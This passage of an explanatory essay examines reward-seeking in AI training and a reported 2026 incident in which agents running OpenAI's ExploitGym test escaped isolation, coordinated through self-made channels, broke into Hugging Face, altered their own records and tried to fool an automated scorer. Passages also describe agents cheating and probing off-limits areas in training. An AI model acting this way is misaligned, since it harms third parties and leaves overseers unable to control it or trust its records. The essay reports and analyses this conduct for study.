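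A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks in training. In 1% of them, it works out what the grader will check and aims for that. In the rest, it uses a trick that works only on that kind of task. Both methods always earn the reward. If all the attempts are at one kind of task, training reinforces the trick 9,900 times and working out what the grader will check 100 times. If the attempts cover 1,000 kinds of task, training reinforces each trick about ten times but still reinforces working out what the grader will check 100 times, provided that this skill carries over between tasks.

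The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model with a similar result. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough, no matter how rare it was at the start. The rarer it was, the more variety this takes.

This complicates Thorstad's hope that more varied training will make mistaken goals rarer. Variety probably helps with a mistake like hoarding keys, because an agent that collects useless keys will score badly in some situations. But adding situations won't correct a competent reward-seeker, because it will score well in the new ones too.

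But strategies other than seeking reward also work across environments. Careful planning does, and so does doing what the user asked, at least wherever the grader can recognise it. Even if variety favours general strategies over local tricks, which general strategy a model learns presumably depends on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Earlier training may matter too. A study of more than 100 sequences of training tasks found that goals an agent learned early could persist and shape the ones it acquired later.

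Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how dangerous AIs would be if reward-seeking did win, comparing reward-seekers and similar systems with "classic schemers", which pursue a hidden long-term goal. Reward-seekers should be easier to defend against at first. Each one cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so they generally have no common goal to conspire for, and many could be satisfied with relatively little. But Redwood expects wildly superhuman ones to pose an enormous risk of loss of control. That prediction concerns systems that don't exist, so experiments on o3 or Olmo can't confirm it.

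### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents with separate tasks worked together while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software, on tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of its systems. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

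OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble partly to tasks that nobody could do. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join in.

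OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to the test online, but METR, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already judged their tasks impossible, and within hours they had found a shortcut to passing answers. They held back from using it because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get around something that didn't exist. This fits Taylor's warning about systems that are skilled at dangerous steps but poor at judging whether those steps are worthwhile.

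A passing score is also a limited goal, but these agents broke into a company over a test they could not pass honestly. Limiting an agent's goal offers little protection while the agent is struggling to reach it.

### How well instrumental convergence explains it

The incident initially appears to demonstrate the thesis. Agents with hundreds of different tasks all sought internet access, login details, control of shared systems and information about the scorer, though no one had told them to. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

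But the incident doesn't test the thesis, which concerns agents whose final goals differ. These agents' tasks differed only in detail, and all of them had the same aim, a passing score from the same scorer, so it is unsurprising that they sought the same things.

Some agents did not prioritize survival, the first item on Bostrom's list. METR found that they volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the group useful information. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those with little of their budget left. A defender of the thesis can say that an agent with no hope of passing has nothing to lose by ending its run. That explains why the volunteers were willing to stop, but not why they spent their last efforts helping others pass. To do that, they would have needed to care about the group or to have learned a habit of cooperating.

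OpenAI reports evidence of such habits. In training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing off-limits parts of their environment, and this became more common as training continued. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams with an official communication tool, and in rare cases they had learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was missing. Other agents probably influenced them too. Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the shared project and were inclined to help their peers.

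The setting mattered as well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating factors, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Instructions had also made a large difference in the shutdown tests. But Joshua Saxe, a security specialist interviewed by Scientific American, called the test "totally normal" and said that what had changed was the models' capability.

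Reward hacking, or earning a score without doing the task as intended, seems to explain the agents' aim better than instrumental reasoning does. Instrumental reasoning helps explain how that aim led them to Hugging Face. Part of what looks like planning may have been repetition, because OpenAI trained the research model when agents in training were already leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet, and in May some agents had used exposed Hugging Face login details. But the agents also set intermediate targets and divided up roles over several days, and in their written reasoning they worked out which steps would help them fool the scorer. The incident therefore supports the modest claim that capable agents will seek access and information when these serve their goal, but it adds little support for the claim that nearly any goal would lead them to do so.

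It offers even less support for the idea that such agents want power over people. In the cases METR examined, agents who wrote about altering their records always meant to deceive the automated scorer, not humans. People still lost control of the agents for several days. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended.

The outside investigation consisted of three people who spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had no access to the research model itself. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the evidence that training instilled the habits comes from OpenAI alone. Although the agents went to great lengths, each had a finite budget and a task that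 would end, unlike a system told to keep improving itself.
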